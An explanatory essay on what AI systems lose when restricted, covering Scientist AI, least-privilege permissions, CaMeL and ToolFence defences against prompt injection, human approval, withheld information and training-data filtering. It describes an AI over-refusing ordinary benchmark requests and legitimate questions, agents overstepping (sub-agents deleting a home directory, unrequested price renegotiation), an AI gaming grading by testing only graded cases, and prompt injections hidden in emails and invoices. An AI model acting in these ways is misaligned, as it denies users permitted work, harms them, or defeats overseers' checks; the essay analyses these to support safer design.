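In a 2019 report, Eric Drexler described comprehensive AI services, a approach that would let AI systems act but limit each one to a particular job. One service might translate, another design circuits and another develop new services. Together they could do almost anything people wanted, without a single agent pursuing one goal across all the services. Drexler didn't claim that this would make agents harmless. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that his intention was "not to disregard agent-focused concerns".

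The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AIs that only answer questions will be slower than agents, and also less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable. Agents are better at acting because they don't have to wait for approval. They should also be better at learning, because they can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and how long to spend on them.

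For example, suppose the task is to find the highest price the mug shop's customers will accept, out of 1,024 possible prices. An agent that sets prices itself can start in the middle and halve the range with each test, finding the answer in 10 tests. A system that only sees the results of randomly chosen prices has to see results for both that price and the next one up, which takes about 1,500 tests on average.

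An oracle can recover much of this advantage by suggesting the tests. Having to change the price ten times would hardly justify giving the AI control of the shop, but for a problem that takes a million tests, the loss would be severe. Gwern's case is also weaker for knowledge that a system can get from existing data. Language models learn a great deal from text they did not choose, and the agents built on them rely heavily on that knowledge.

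### Restrictions under competition

Gwern's economic prediction has held up well so far. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous AI, which they consider more dangerous.

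A simple model of a contest shows what this pressure depends on. Two companies each choose a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the company's system causes no catastrophe if that company wins the market. Performance is 1 − ts, where t is the safety tax. Each company's chance of winning is proportional to its performance raised to the power r, so a high r means that even a small lead is valuable. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets v. If there is one, both get 0. When each company makes its best choice given what the other does, both choose

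s = 2 / (t × (2 + r(1 − v)))

or 1, if the formula gives more than 1.

| Safety tax (t) | Value of a lead (r) | Loser's payoff (v) | Safety both choose (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

When a lead becomes more valuable, both companies cut safety, so neither gains an advantage. Halving the tax doubles the safety they choose. Safety also rises when the loser shares in the benefits. The model makes two favorable assumptions about the companies, that they know the risk and that they would suffer from the catastrophe themselves. A company that underestimates the danger will choose less safety than the model predicts.

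Bengio and colleagues see global coordination as the only way out of such a race. They hope countries would agree on limits more easily if a safer kind of AI could supply many of the same benefits. This hope is part of their case for their proposal.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose a two-part system called Scientist AI. A world model produces theories that might explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The system gives more weight to theories that fit the data and are simple. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting weight.

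The system averages over theories instead of choosing one. Suppose a theory with a weight of 60% implies that a new glaze for mugs is harmless, and another with a weight of 40% implies that it has a 50% chance of making customers ill. The system reports a 20% chance of harm. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would report no risk.

A language model trained on a supplier's claim that its mugs are dishwasher-safe learns to write similar claims, whereas the Scientist AI would record that the supplier said so and treat the truth of the claim as a separate question. The Scientist AI should therefore be able to learn from people's writing without adopting their goals.

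Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals, and the ability to act. Their Scientist AI is intelligent but has very little ability to act and is meant to have no goals. Its training compares its probabilities with a fixed set of data and never rewards it for what happens after people read an answer. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next. When a prediction might influence events, users can ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, as with the counterfactual oracle.

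Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They prove that, at every point in training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Untrained, randomly initialized predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the correct probabilities, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

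The proof takes only a few lines, and the argument depends almost entirely on C and R being small, though nobody can calculate either one directly in practice. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and seriously harming 100 users would require it to approve 100 bad replies to each. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But real errors are seldom independent, and a single false belief about how manipulation works could produce all 10,000. They have a better reason for expecting C to be small, which is that training that doesn't use the consequences of answers has no direct way to select for harmful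 ones.

The Scientist AI would probably perform worse than an agent in several ways other than accuracy. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That may be true of the predictor, because an honest prediction can also be the most accurate one.

The predictor would suggest the experiments most likely to settle which theory is right, but people would have to carry them out or simulate them. Separate code could run searches and use other tools for it. However, the safety argument covers only the predictor, not an agent built around it, and the agent is the product that would have to compete with other agents.

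The system would also refuse some legitimate questions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that revealing this number would cause harm, so the system returns "noprediction". A toxicologist with a good reason to ask would get the same reply.

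The design also would not stop people from using it to build an agent. They could ask the system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and then ask again. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a second copy of the system to block dangerous requests, but accept that laws and treaties would also be necessary.

It is still uncertain whether the full system would be accurate enough to be useful. In 2025 its designers conceded that researchers had tried the main inference methods only on short theories in particular fields. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for separating facts from claims, but not a complete method.

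The project has attracted a good deal of support. Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing core parts of the system. A PR Newswire release from September reports that Canada and Germany have jointly promised up to $300 million. The immediate goal, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, is a guardrail that other companies could attach to their existing models. A complete alternative to ChatGPT or Claude would come later, if at all. A guardrail wouldn't have to replace agents, so the work it can't do itself would matter much less.

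### Valuable work that arrives as text

Some valuable AI work consists entirely of text. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) notes that methods that generate and score many candidate solutions have improved bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Forecasts are also text, and the Scientist AI is designed to produce them.

A pure oracle may not be able to do all of this work, however. A forecasting system may need to search the news, and a proof-finding system may need to run programs and test many drafts that fail. These are actions, even if users see only the final text. The systems could do some of them on a sealed computer with a saved copy of the web. This would preserve much of the benefit, though the copy would soon be out of date for forecasting.

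A low-bandwidth oracle could give a probability by choosing from a list of 101 percentages, which takes less than 7 bits, but it could not deliver a long proof. A counterfactual oracle could deliver one, and a program could score the proof by checking each step, without anyone reading it. Forecasts also suit a counterfactual oracle, although they could not be scored until the outcomes were known.

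Checking a candidate solution is much harder in medicine and biology. Zitnik contrasts them with mathematics, where it takes almost no effort. A biological experiment is slow and expensive, and its result may settle only part of the question. An AI system therefore has to learn over days or months from rare, delayed and noisy feedback.

Restricting an AI to answering questions delays work less when each step is already slow, as in biology. If an experiment takes a week and a scientist needs an hour to approve and start it, the human step adds less than 1% to the time. A programming agent that runs a one-second test after every change would take thousands of times as long if it had to wait an hour for a person to approve each test. The mug shop is closer to the programming case. Its owner could easily place one stock order a week on an oracle's advice, but if she also had to send every customer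 reply herself, she would have little reason to use the AI at all.

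## What does an agent lose when its permissions are cut?

Many kinds of agent fall between an oracle and an unrestricted agent, with permission to take some actions but not others. For example, the owner of the mug shop could let an agent answer customers but not pay suppliers. How much extra work this makes for her depends on how well the permissions fit the job.

The usual guide for cutting permissions is the principle of least privilege, an old rule of computer security that gives each task only the access it needs. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) applies it to AI agents. In its version, an agent should have as little authority as possible, and should get it only when needed and by explicit grant. This is hard to do well. Agents are valuable because they are flexible, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that this tempts developers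 to give them many tools and passwords at the start.

The same paper defines least privilege at five levels. For an agent that pays the shop's bills, they might look like this:

- **Tools:** the agent has a payment tool but no email tool.
- **Steps:** it can use the payment tool only after it has read a bill.
- **Arguments:** it can pay only the account and the amount on that bill.
- **Data:** it sees the bill but not the rest of the shop's accounts.
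- **Delegation:** if it asks a second agent to read the bill, the second agent can't pay anyone.

Developers can run the agent's programs in a sandbox, an isolated computer where a mistake can't damage anything else, but the agent then can't test its work on the live shop. Read-only web access lets an agent look up a price but not place an order. Requesting a page still sends some information to the site, so developers may also limit the agent to a list of approved sites, but it then misses any useful site they didn't think to include. They can also have the agent pause for confirmation before an irreversible step, such as a payment.

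Shah and colleagues recommend treating an AI system as an untrusted insider, the way a security team plans for an employee who might misuse their access. A specialized agent can be limited more tightly than an employee. Someone who packs a shop's orders and does its accounts needs access to both the storeroom and the bank. The shop could instead use one agent for each job, and neither would need the other's permissions.

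### An email assistant with five tasks

Suppose the owner gives an assistant full access to her mailbox and asks it to do five things. She then considers two restrictions. One removes its permission to send email, and the other lets it send only to people on a contact list she maintains.

| | Full access | No sending | Known contacts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | | | |
| Summarize today's mail | Done | Done | Done |
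| Find an old invoice | Done | Done | Done |
| Draft a reply to a complaint for her to check | Done | Done | Done |
| Confirm Thursday's delivery with the usual supplier | Done | Draft only | Done |
| Answer a new customer's question | Done | Draft only | Draft only |
| **Harms** | | | |
| The customer list goes to a stranger | Possible | Removed | Removed |
| The supplier gets an order for 5,000 mugs instead of 50 | Possible | Removed | Possible |
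| The assistant deletes an unpaid invoice | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Without the right to send, the assistant can still complete three of the five tasks, and for the other two it leaves a draft for the owner to check and send. Letting it send only to people on the contact list allows it to complete a fourth task but brings back the risk of a bad order. Neither restriction stops the assistant from deleting an invoice. None of the five tasks involves deleting anything, so the owner can also remove that right without affecting them.

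Counting kinds of task can be misleading, because some come up much more often than others. If 30 of the 40 emails the shop sends each day go to new customers, an assistant limited to the contact list leaves the owner to send those 30 herself. She could relax the rule and let the assistant reply to anyone who has written to the shop. But then a stranger could write in, and the assistant might include the customer list in its reply.

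Wrongly blocked actions also cause more failures on longer tasks. Suppose permissions block 2% of the steps an agent legitimately needs, and any blocked step ruins the task. The agent would finish 82% of ten-step tasks, but only 36% of fifty-step tasks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring these false denials, delays and the burden on users, as well as the share of attacks that a restriction prevents.

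### Separating instructions from data

Many of these attacks are prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. A language model receives its user's request and that material as one stream of text, so it may follow instructions from either.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, deals with this by restricting what each part of a system can see and do. The name is short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) both describe the design. Suppose the owner asks for the total on her latest supplier invoice to be emailed to her accountant:

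1. A planning model reads only her request. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the total and emails it to the accountant.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the invoice, which the planning model never sees.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the total.
4. The software labels the total with where it came from and who may read it. Before the email goes out, the software checks these labels against a set of rules and allows or refuses the action.

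If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to a stranger, the agent doesn't send it, because no step in the program does that. The hidden text could still make the second model return the wrong total. CaMeL's separation therefore protects the choice of actions much better than it protects the content.

The design also rules out some legitimate tasks. The owner can't usefully ask the agent to "do whatever my supplier's last email says", because the planning model has to write the program before anything reads the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failed tasks had a milder form of this problem. An agent with CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its program, so it can't add a step after an unexpected result, as an ordinary agent can.

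### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo, the standard test for such defences, has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel software, plus attacks hidden in the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted it so that one agent assigns work to several specialized agents, and gave each agent CaMeL's separation but no rules about labels. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) ran CaMeL on the original AgentDojo with a different model.

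| Model | Tasks solved without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-max | 66.3% | 43.1% | 21.2% | 0.0% |

The first three rows come from Peters-Gill and colleagues and the last from Li and colleagues. GPT-4.1 lost about half of its completed tasks and GPT-5.5 about 15%, probably because a better planner accounts for more of what can go wrong. But GPT-5.5 also had the least to gain, since none of the attacks worked on it anyway. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean it is immune. The test uses a fixed set of attacks, and a large public competition found attacks that worked on every leading model it covered.

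A more capable model doesn't always lose less performance. On AssetOpsBench, a test about maintaining industrial equipment, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored about the same without CaMeL, at 87.5% and 88.4%. With CaMeL, GPT-5.5's score fell by 5 percentage points and Fable 5's by 21. On the AgentDojo tasks, Fable 5 refused more than half of the ordinary requests, perhaps because they resembled a security test. On the 45 requests it didn't refuse, CaMeL lowered its success rate from 91.1% to 84.4%.

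Closing the last gaps in security can substantially reduce how many tasks an agent solves. Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested a stricter version of CaMeL that keeps instructions and data apart when one agent passes work to another. It stopped every attack, compared with 99.8% for ordinary CaMeL, but lowered the share of tasks solved by a further 7 points for GPT-5.5 and 13 for GPT-4.1.

The figures also depend on who runs the test. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an agent with CaMeL solved 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, and none of 629 attacks on it succeeded. An agent with the paper's own defence solved 59 of the tasks. Both *SecureClaw* and *ToolFence* compare CaMeL with a system their researchers built, and people usually tune their own system more carefully than a rival's.

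CaMeL also takes much longer to run. Li and colleagues measured 12.95 times the run time of an undefended agent on a subset of tasks, so a 20-second job would take more than four minutes. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports a slowdown of roughly 10 to 100 times. The delay would matter to a customer waiting in a chat window, but hardly at all for a report the owner reads the next morning.

Planning in advance is hardest when an agent works a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because the plan has to allow for every window and pop-up that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapted CaMeL to this kind of work. An average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan dealt with situations that never came up. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the best closed models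 kept at most 57% of their usual performance. Some smaller open models improved by up to 19%, so a detailed plan may help a model that is bad at improvising.

Restrictions reduce performance much less when the work doesn't depend on untrusted text. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) tested a system that checks an agent's actions against rules prepared during development. On two benchmarks, the system reduced task success and speed by less than 5%. On AgentDojo, the overhead was 48%, mainly because so many of the tasks require the agent to act on information from untrusted sources.

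### More precise permissions

A coarse restriction can greatly reduce performance and still let some attacks through. Li and colleagues tested a filter that controls only which tools an agent can use. With Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, it cut successful attacks from 21.2% to 1.5%, but tasks solved also fell from 66.3% to 48.3%. Such a filter also can't block a payment to a thief's account without blocking correct payments, since both use the same tool.

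Their own system, ToolFence, sets narrower permissions. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads only the user's request and lists the actions the request calls for, along with where each important value must come from and how many times the agent can act. If the user asks the agent to pay a particular bill, it can make one payment, to the account on that bill. Ordinary software then checks every action against the list. If the agent needs something that isn't on the list, another model, kept apart from the untrusted data, decides whether the request justifies adding it.

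With ToolFence, the agent solved 64.3% of tasks, 2 percentage points fewer than with no defence, and no attacks succeeded. It took 1.63 times as long. When the data contained attacks, it solved more of the user's tasks than the undefended agent, 62.1% against 55.2%, because the attacks distracted it less. On these figures, the restricted agent would complete more tasks overall if attacks appeared in more than about 22% of them. Few mailboxes contain that many attacks, so the main reason to use ToolFence in most jobs is still the harm it prevents.

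In a second test, Li and colleagues showed how much each extra detail in a permission adds. They collected actions that an agent proposed in simulated banking tasks, labelled them as authorized or not, and made the permissions more specific one step at a time:

| What the permission specifies | Unauthorized actions allowed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | 89% | 42% |
| Also where its inputs come from | 85% | 41% |
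| Also the stage of the task | 45% | 42% |
| Also the number of uses | 6% | 40% |

None of the permission settings blocked an authorized action, and the agent completed nearly as many tasks under the tightest setting as under the loosest. The improvement in safety is probably exaggerated, though, because unauthorized actions that came at the wrong stage or repeated an earlier action were added to the test, and the last two checks catch those kinds of action.

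An agent also needs to be able to gain permissions during a task, because nobody can foresee every step. On another benchmark, with the Llama 3.3 70B model, Li and colleagues turned off ToolFence's ability to add permissions, so it refused every unforeseen step. Under attack, the agent's task success rate fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% it achieved with no defence. The rate of successful attacks fell only from 5.1% to 4.8%.

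ToolFence is much less effective against attacks that take many steps. In a test with Qwen3-max, 29.4% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 76.3% without a defence.

### Asking a person first

Confirmation relies on people's limited time and attention, although it seems to avoid false denials because a person can approve any action that makes sense. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents that work with users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users turn on a "YOLO mode" that allows everything, because otherwise they would face hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of the 105, including some of those 80, the prompts gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show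 what the script will do.

(These reports can't show how often approval fails, because people seldom write a report when nothing goes wrong.)

Permanently allowing a whole type of action reduces the number of approval prompts, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that it also quietly widens what the agent can do. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, a long record of approvals may reflect only habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, rather than trust in the agent.

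*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people supervise an agent better when they set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. In another, a model reviewed the actions. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

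The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing the rules was included. People with rules also blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who judged every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. People in this group approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through.

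This result doesn't fit a simple account of approval fatigue, because the people who saw fewer prompts approved more of the actions they should have refused. Perhaps having written rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The experiment can't show whether this is the reason, because the three arrangements differed in several ways at once, as Yan acknowledges.

It makes more sense to save people's attention for the actions that matter most. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Software blocks the most dangerous ones, approves the low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. The email assistant could read mail freely but not erase it permanently, and it would have to ask before writing to a stranger. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests that each approval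 prompt show whether the action can be undone, with a stronger warning if it can't.

Even careful approval does not prevent all unwanted behaviour. Participants in that study had seen agents do more than they were asked to while staying within their permissions. An assistant with permission to email the supplier might confirm Thursday's delivery and then start renegotiating the price without being asked.

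### Efficiency before safeguards

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams building software-engineering agents are sometimes reluctant to add safeguards that might limit performance, even when they recognize the danger. The study drew on interviews with 20 people who build these agents at 12 organizations, and a survey of 80 more. One participant said, "For efficiency, we run with our eyes closed." Competition between companies adds to the pressure to leave safeguards out.

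The interviews don't show how common this is, because 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies and all of them were describing their own field's products. The interviews also don't show how much the missing safeguards would have reduced performance. CaMeL might have halved the work an agent could do, while removing an agent's unused permission to delete files would have had no effect.

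A goal-directed agent may also treat a restriction as an obstacle to finishing its task. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing the most important limits below the level of instructions, with software that intercepts the agent's actions, least-privilege access, sandboxes and explicit human authorization. In their survey, 81% rated this approach as effective. Agents can also lose their instructions. One interviewee described an agent that started several thousand sub-agents, which ran out of working memory, forgot their instructions and deleted the user's home directory. Denying the sub-agents permission to delete that directory would have prevented this even after they forgot their instructions.

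Training can make an agent less likely to test these limits. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 computer tasks and penalized it for using more authority than each task needed. On 500 new tasks, the share of attempts that were both successful and safe rose from 64.4% to 98.5%, while errors involving excess authority fell from 4.6% to 0.8%. Most of the rise in safe successes probably came from the model getting better at the tasks, since excess-authority errors were too rare to account for it. Still, the penalty didn't stop the model from learning the tasks. Tu and Tu regard such training as extra protection that doesn't replace permission checks or sandboxes.

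Microsoft takes a similar view of what a model should learn in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026. The draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule. A benchmark that counts only finished tasks would score this obedience as a failure, as it would for the agent in *Instrumental Choices* that reported a budget shortfall and stopped. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published, so no one had measured how often its models would have to give up.

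In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This makes the tests less realistic, because saved or simulated pages can't show how an agent handles a site that has just changed. But no customer relies on a test agent to complete an order, so an evaluation loses less without live access than a working shop would.

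## What does an AI lose when information is kept from it?

Developers can limit what an AI system knows by restricting its live observations, its memory of earlier sessions or the data it learns from. In a broad sense, all three are sensors. If an agent has the right goal and nobody else reacts to what it knows, removing a sensor can't improve its decisions and may make them worse. But if its goal is flawed, the designer may be better off when the agent knows less.

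### The value of free information

Suppose a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Of its patients, 70% have disease A and 30% have disease B, and each treatment cures only one of the diseases. Without a test, the AI does best by treating everyone for A, which is right 70% of the time. A test that identifies the correct disease 90% of the time raises this to 90%, so removing the test lowers the AI's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

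A bad test is worth less but does no harm. If the test were right only 60% of the time, 61% of the patients who tested positive for B would actually have A, so the AI would treat them for A anyway and still be right 70% of the time overall. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, quotes the statistician L. J. Savage's explanation that "the person is free to ignore the observation".

I. J. Good gave a short proof in 1967. In symbols,

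Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ E[U(a) | e] ≥ maxₐ E[U(a)]

Here e is a possible test result, a is an action and U(a) is the action's value to the agent. The left side is the average value of choosing after seeing the result, and the right side is the value of choosing without it. With the 90% test, the result is "A" for 66% of patients, and treating them for A is right 95.5% of the time. For the other 34%, treating for B is right 79.4% of the time, so treatment is right for 90% of patients overall. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 2022) extends Good's proof to uncertain evidence, such as a blurred X-ray.

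David Blackwell had already proved a related result in 1951. One source of information is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when the second amounts to a noisier copy of the first. If the laboratory replaced a quarter of its results with coin flips, the test's accuracy would fall to 80%, and so would the AI's. Blurring a sensor is therefore a milder version of removing it. But in most pairs of sensors, neither is a noisier copy of the other, so a developer usually can't say which matters more without knowing the task.

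According to Wheeler, Good's result holds only if the information is free, the agent chooses the best action by its own standards, its preferences stay the same, and it updates its beliefs correctly. Language models often fail the last condition. In the ToolFence experiments, an undefended agent completed fewer of its user's tasks when the data contained attacks that it could have ignored.

Information can also hurt an agent when others know the agent has it. Wheeler recounts a game by the economist Martin Osborne that can be applied to the mug shop. Next month either red or blue mugs will be popular, with equal probability. The shop's agent can order a mixed box or a single colour, and the supplier decides whether to give a discount. With the discount, the mixed box is worth 2 to the shop, the right colour 3 and the wrong colour nothing. Without it, each order is worth a quarter as much.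 The supplier earns 1 if it gives no discount. If it gives the discount, it earns 2 on a mixed box and nothing on a single colour.

An agent that can't predict the popular colour orders the mixed box, since a single colour is worth only 1.5 on average. The supplier therefore gives the discount, and the shop gets 2. If the agent has a perfect forecast and the supplier knows it, the supplier expects an order for a single colour and withholds the discount, so the shop gets only 0.75. If the shop could keep the forecast secret, it would get 3. Wheeler argues that free information can be harmful even without a second player, if the decision-maker's beliefs are ranges of probability, such as 10% to 90%, instead of single numbers.

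### When the designer gains by hiding something

By Good's theorem, information helps an agent achieve its own goal. If that goal differs from the designer's, the same information can make the designer worse off.

Suppose the designer of the medical AI grades 10% of its cases. A right treatment in a graded case earns 100 points, and running the test always subtracts 1 point for the time it takes. If the AI can't tell which cases the designer will grade, testing a patient earns 0.1 × 90 − 1 = 8 points on average, and skipping the test earns 0.1 × 70 = 7, so it tests everyone. If a second sensor then reveals which cases the designer will grade, the AI still tests those patients but has no reason to test the others.

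| | AI can't tell which cases count | AI can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 100% | 10% |
| Right treatments in graded cases | 90% | 90% |
| Right treatments in all cases | 90% | 72% |
| AI's average score per case | 8.0 | 8.9 |

Removing the second sensor lowers the AI's score but raises its true success by 18 points. The designer can't see this improvement because the grades are 90% either way. If the AI cared about every patient, the second sensor would do no harm, because the AI would run the test whether or not a case counted.

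Hiding which cases are graded works only if the designer grades often enough. Testing an unknown case raises the chance of choosing the right treatment by 20 percentage points, but testing is worthwhile for the AI only if the designer grades more than 5% of cases. At 4%, an AI that can't tell graded cases from ungraded ones would test nobody and be right 70% of the time. With the second sensor, it would test the graded patients and be right 70.8% of the time.

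To choose what to withhold, the designer therefore has to guess how the agent's goal is flawed. The medical test and the grading sensor both give accurate information, but the designer should remove only one of them.

### An AI that knows only science

In 2020, Evan Hubinger described a drastic way to withhold information, which he called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal activity to make sure it wasn't modeling anything else. A model with almost no information about people should be much worse at tricking them.

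Such a model could still be very valuable. Hubinger's examples were protein folding and nanotechnology, and he thought the economic gains from purely technical problems might exceed those from any other use of advanced AI. But it would be useless for work that involves people. For example, it could calculate the firing temperature of a new glaze for the mug shop but not answer a customer's complaint.

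Hubinger saw a more serious loss in safety research. The model couldn't help people align later AI systems with human intentions, because its own safety would depend on never thinking about humans. The technology it provides might even make matters worse, by making powerful AI easier to build but no safer. He also warned that a model that thinks only about science could create other models that think about other things too.

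His proposal depends on inspection tools that can reliably detect what a model is thinking about. It also needs training data with no trace of people in it. Ordinary scientific papers don't qualify, because a capable model could learn a good deal about humans from the authors, funders and disputes they mention.

### Filtering out hazardous biology

A developer could instead leave a single dangerous subject out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous questions, but a user can usually undo this with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on new text). The researchers hoped that teaching a model knowledge it had never learned would be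 harder than undoing its refusals.

The filter has two stages. First, a quick search flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents are not flagged and stay in the training data. A small language model then reads the flagged documents and decides which ones to remove. The whole process used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

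The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data and another only on documents that passed the word search. A third had the same filter for most of its training, but during the last 50 billion tokens the second filtering stage could readmit documents that the search had flagged.

The models' dangerous knowledge was measured with WMDP-Bio, which asks multiple-choice questions about facts that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, where chance is 25%, so questions that other models could answer from the options alone were removed. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to assess each answer separately. They did somewhat better when they could compare the options, but still worse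 than the unfiltered model.

The filtered models' ignorance was also fairly durable. It withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant biology, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards could. The main alternative, circuit breaking, disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not affect the filtered models' ignorance.

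O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss of general ability when they tested common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology. This is good evidence that a narrow filter can have little effect on performance for most users. The mug shop's agent, for example, would never need the removed text.

The loss in performance is probably greater for biologists. In the last part of training, the word search flagged 9.4% of documents. The second stage classified almost half of those as harmless, so the two stages together removed 5.0% of all documents. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they warn that this may affect models in ways that standard tests don't detect. They expect better filters to reduce the problem.

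The experiment has other limits. The models were small and weaker than others of their size, and the questions tested recall of facts, not the ability to carry out a dangerous project. A determined attacker could fine-tune for more than 10,000 steps. Finding good training material might be harder, since WMDP's questions and texts cost over $200,000 to produce.

### Why ignorance is hard to maintain

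A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information if it is given the text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. An agent with a search tool can therefore recover much of what its developer removed. The researchers note that the AI may add little danger in such cases, because a person could use the same search tool.

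This weakness can also reduce what users lose to filtering. A company that runs its own model could keep the removed material in a database and let only trusted users' sessions read it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests a similar arrangement, with a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would then lose little except the time it takes to get approval. Neither arrangement works for an open-weight model, because the developer can't control who uses it.

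Some arrangement of this kind is necessary because many legitimate tasks require the same facts as misuse, and a filter can't remove those facts for one use and keep them for the other. For example, WMDP-Bio covers viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. A model that knows nothing about them is less useful to a terrorist, but also to a doctor who works on gene therapy.

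Capable models can also infer what nobody told them. Suppose the owner of the mug shop hides her wholesale prices so that the agent can't reveal them to a rival. If the agent sees 100 mugs arrive on the day the bank balance falls by $400, it can work out that they cost $4 each. To keep the price secret, she would also have to hide the deliveries or the balance, and the agent needs both to manage the stock.

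Filtering seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. They suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. A tendency to be rude or comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge, and a model may need some examples of bad behaviour to recognize and avoid it. This would explain why the results differ, but it is a guess.

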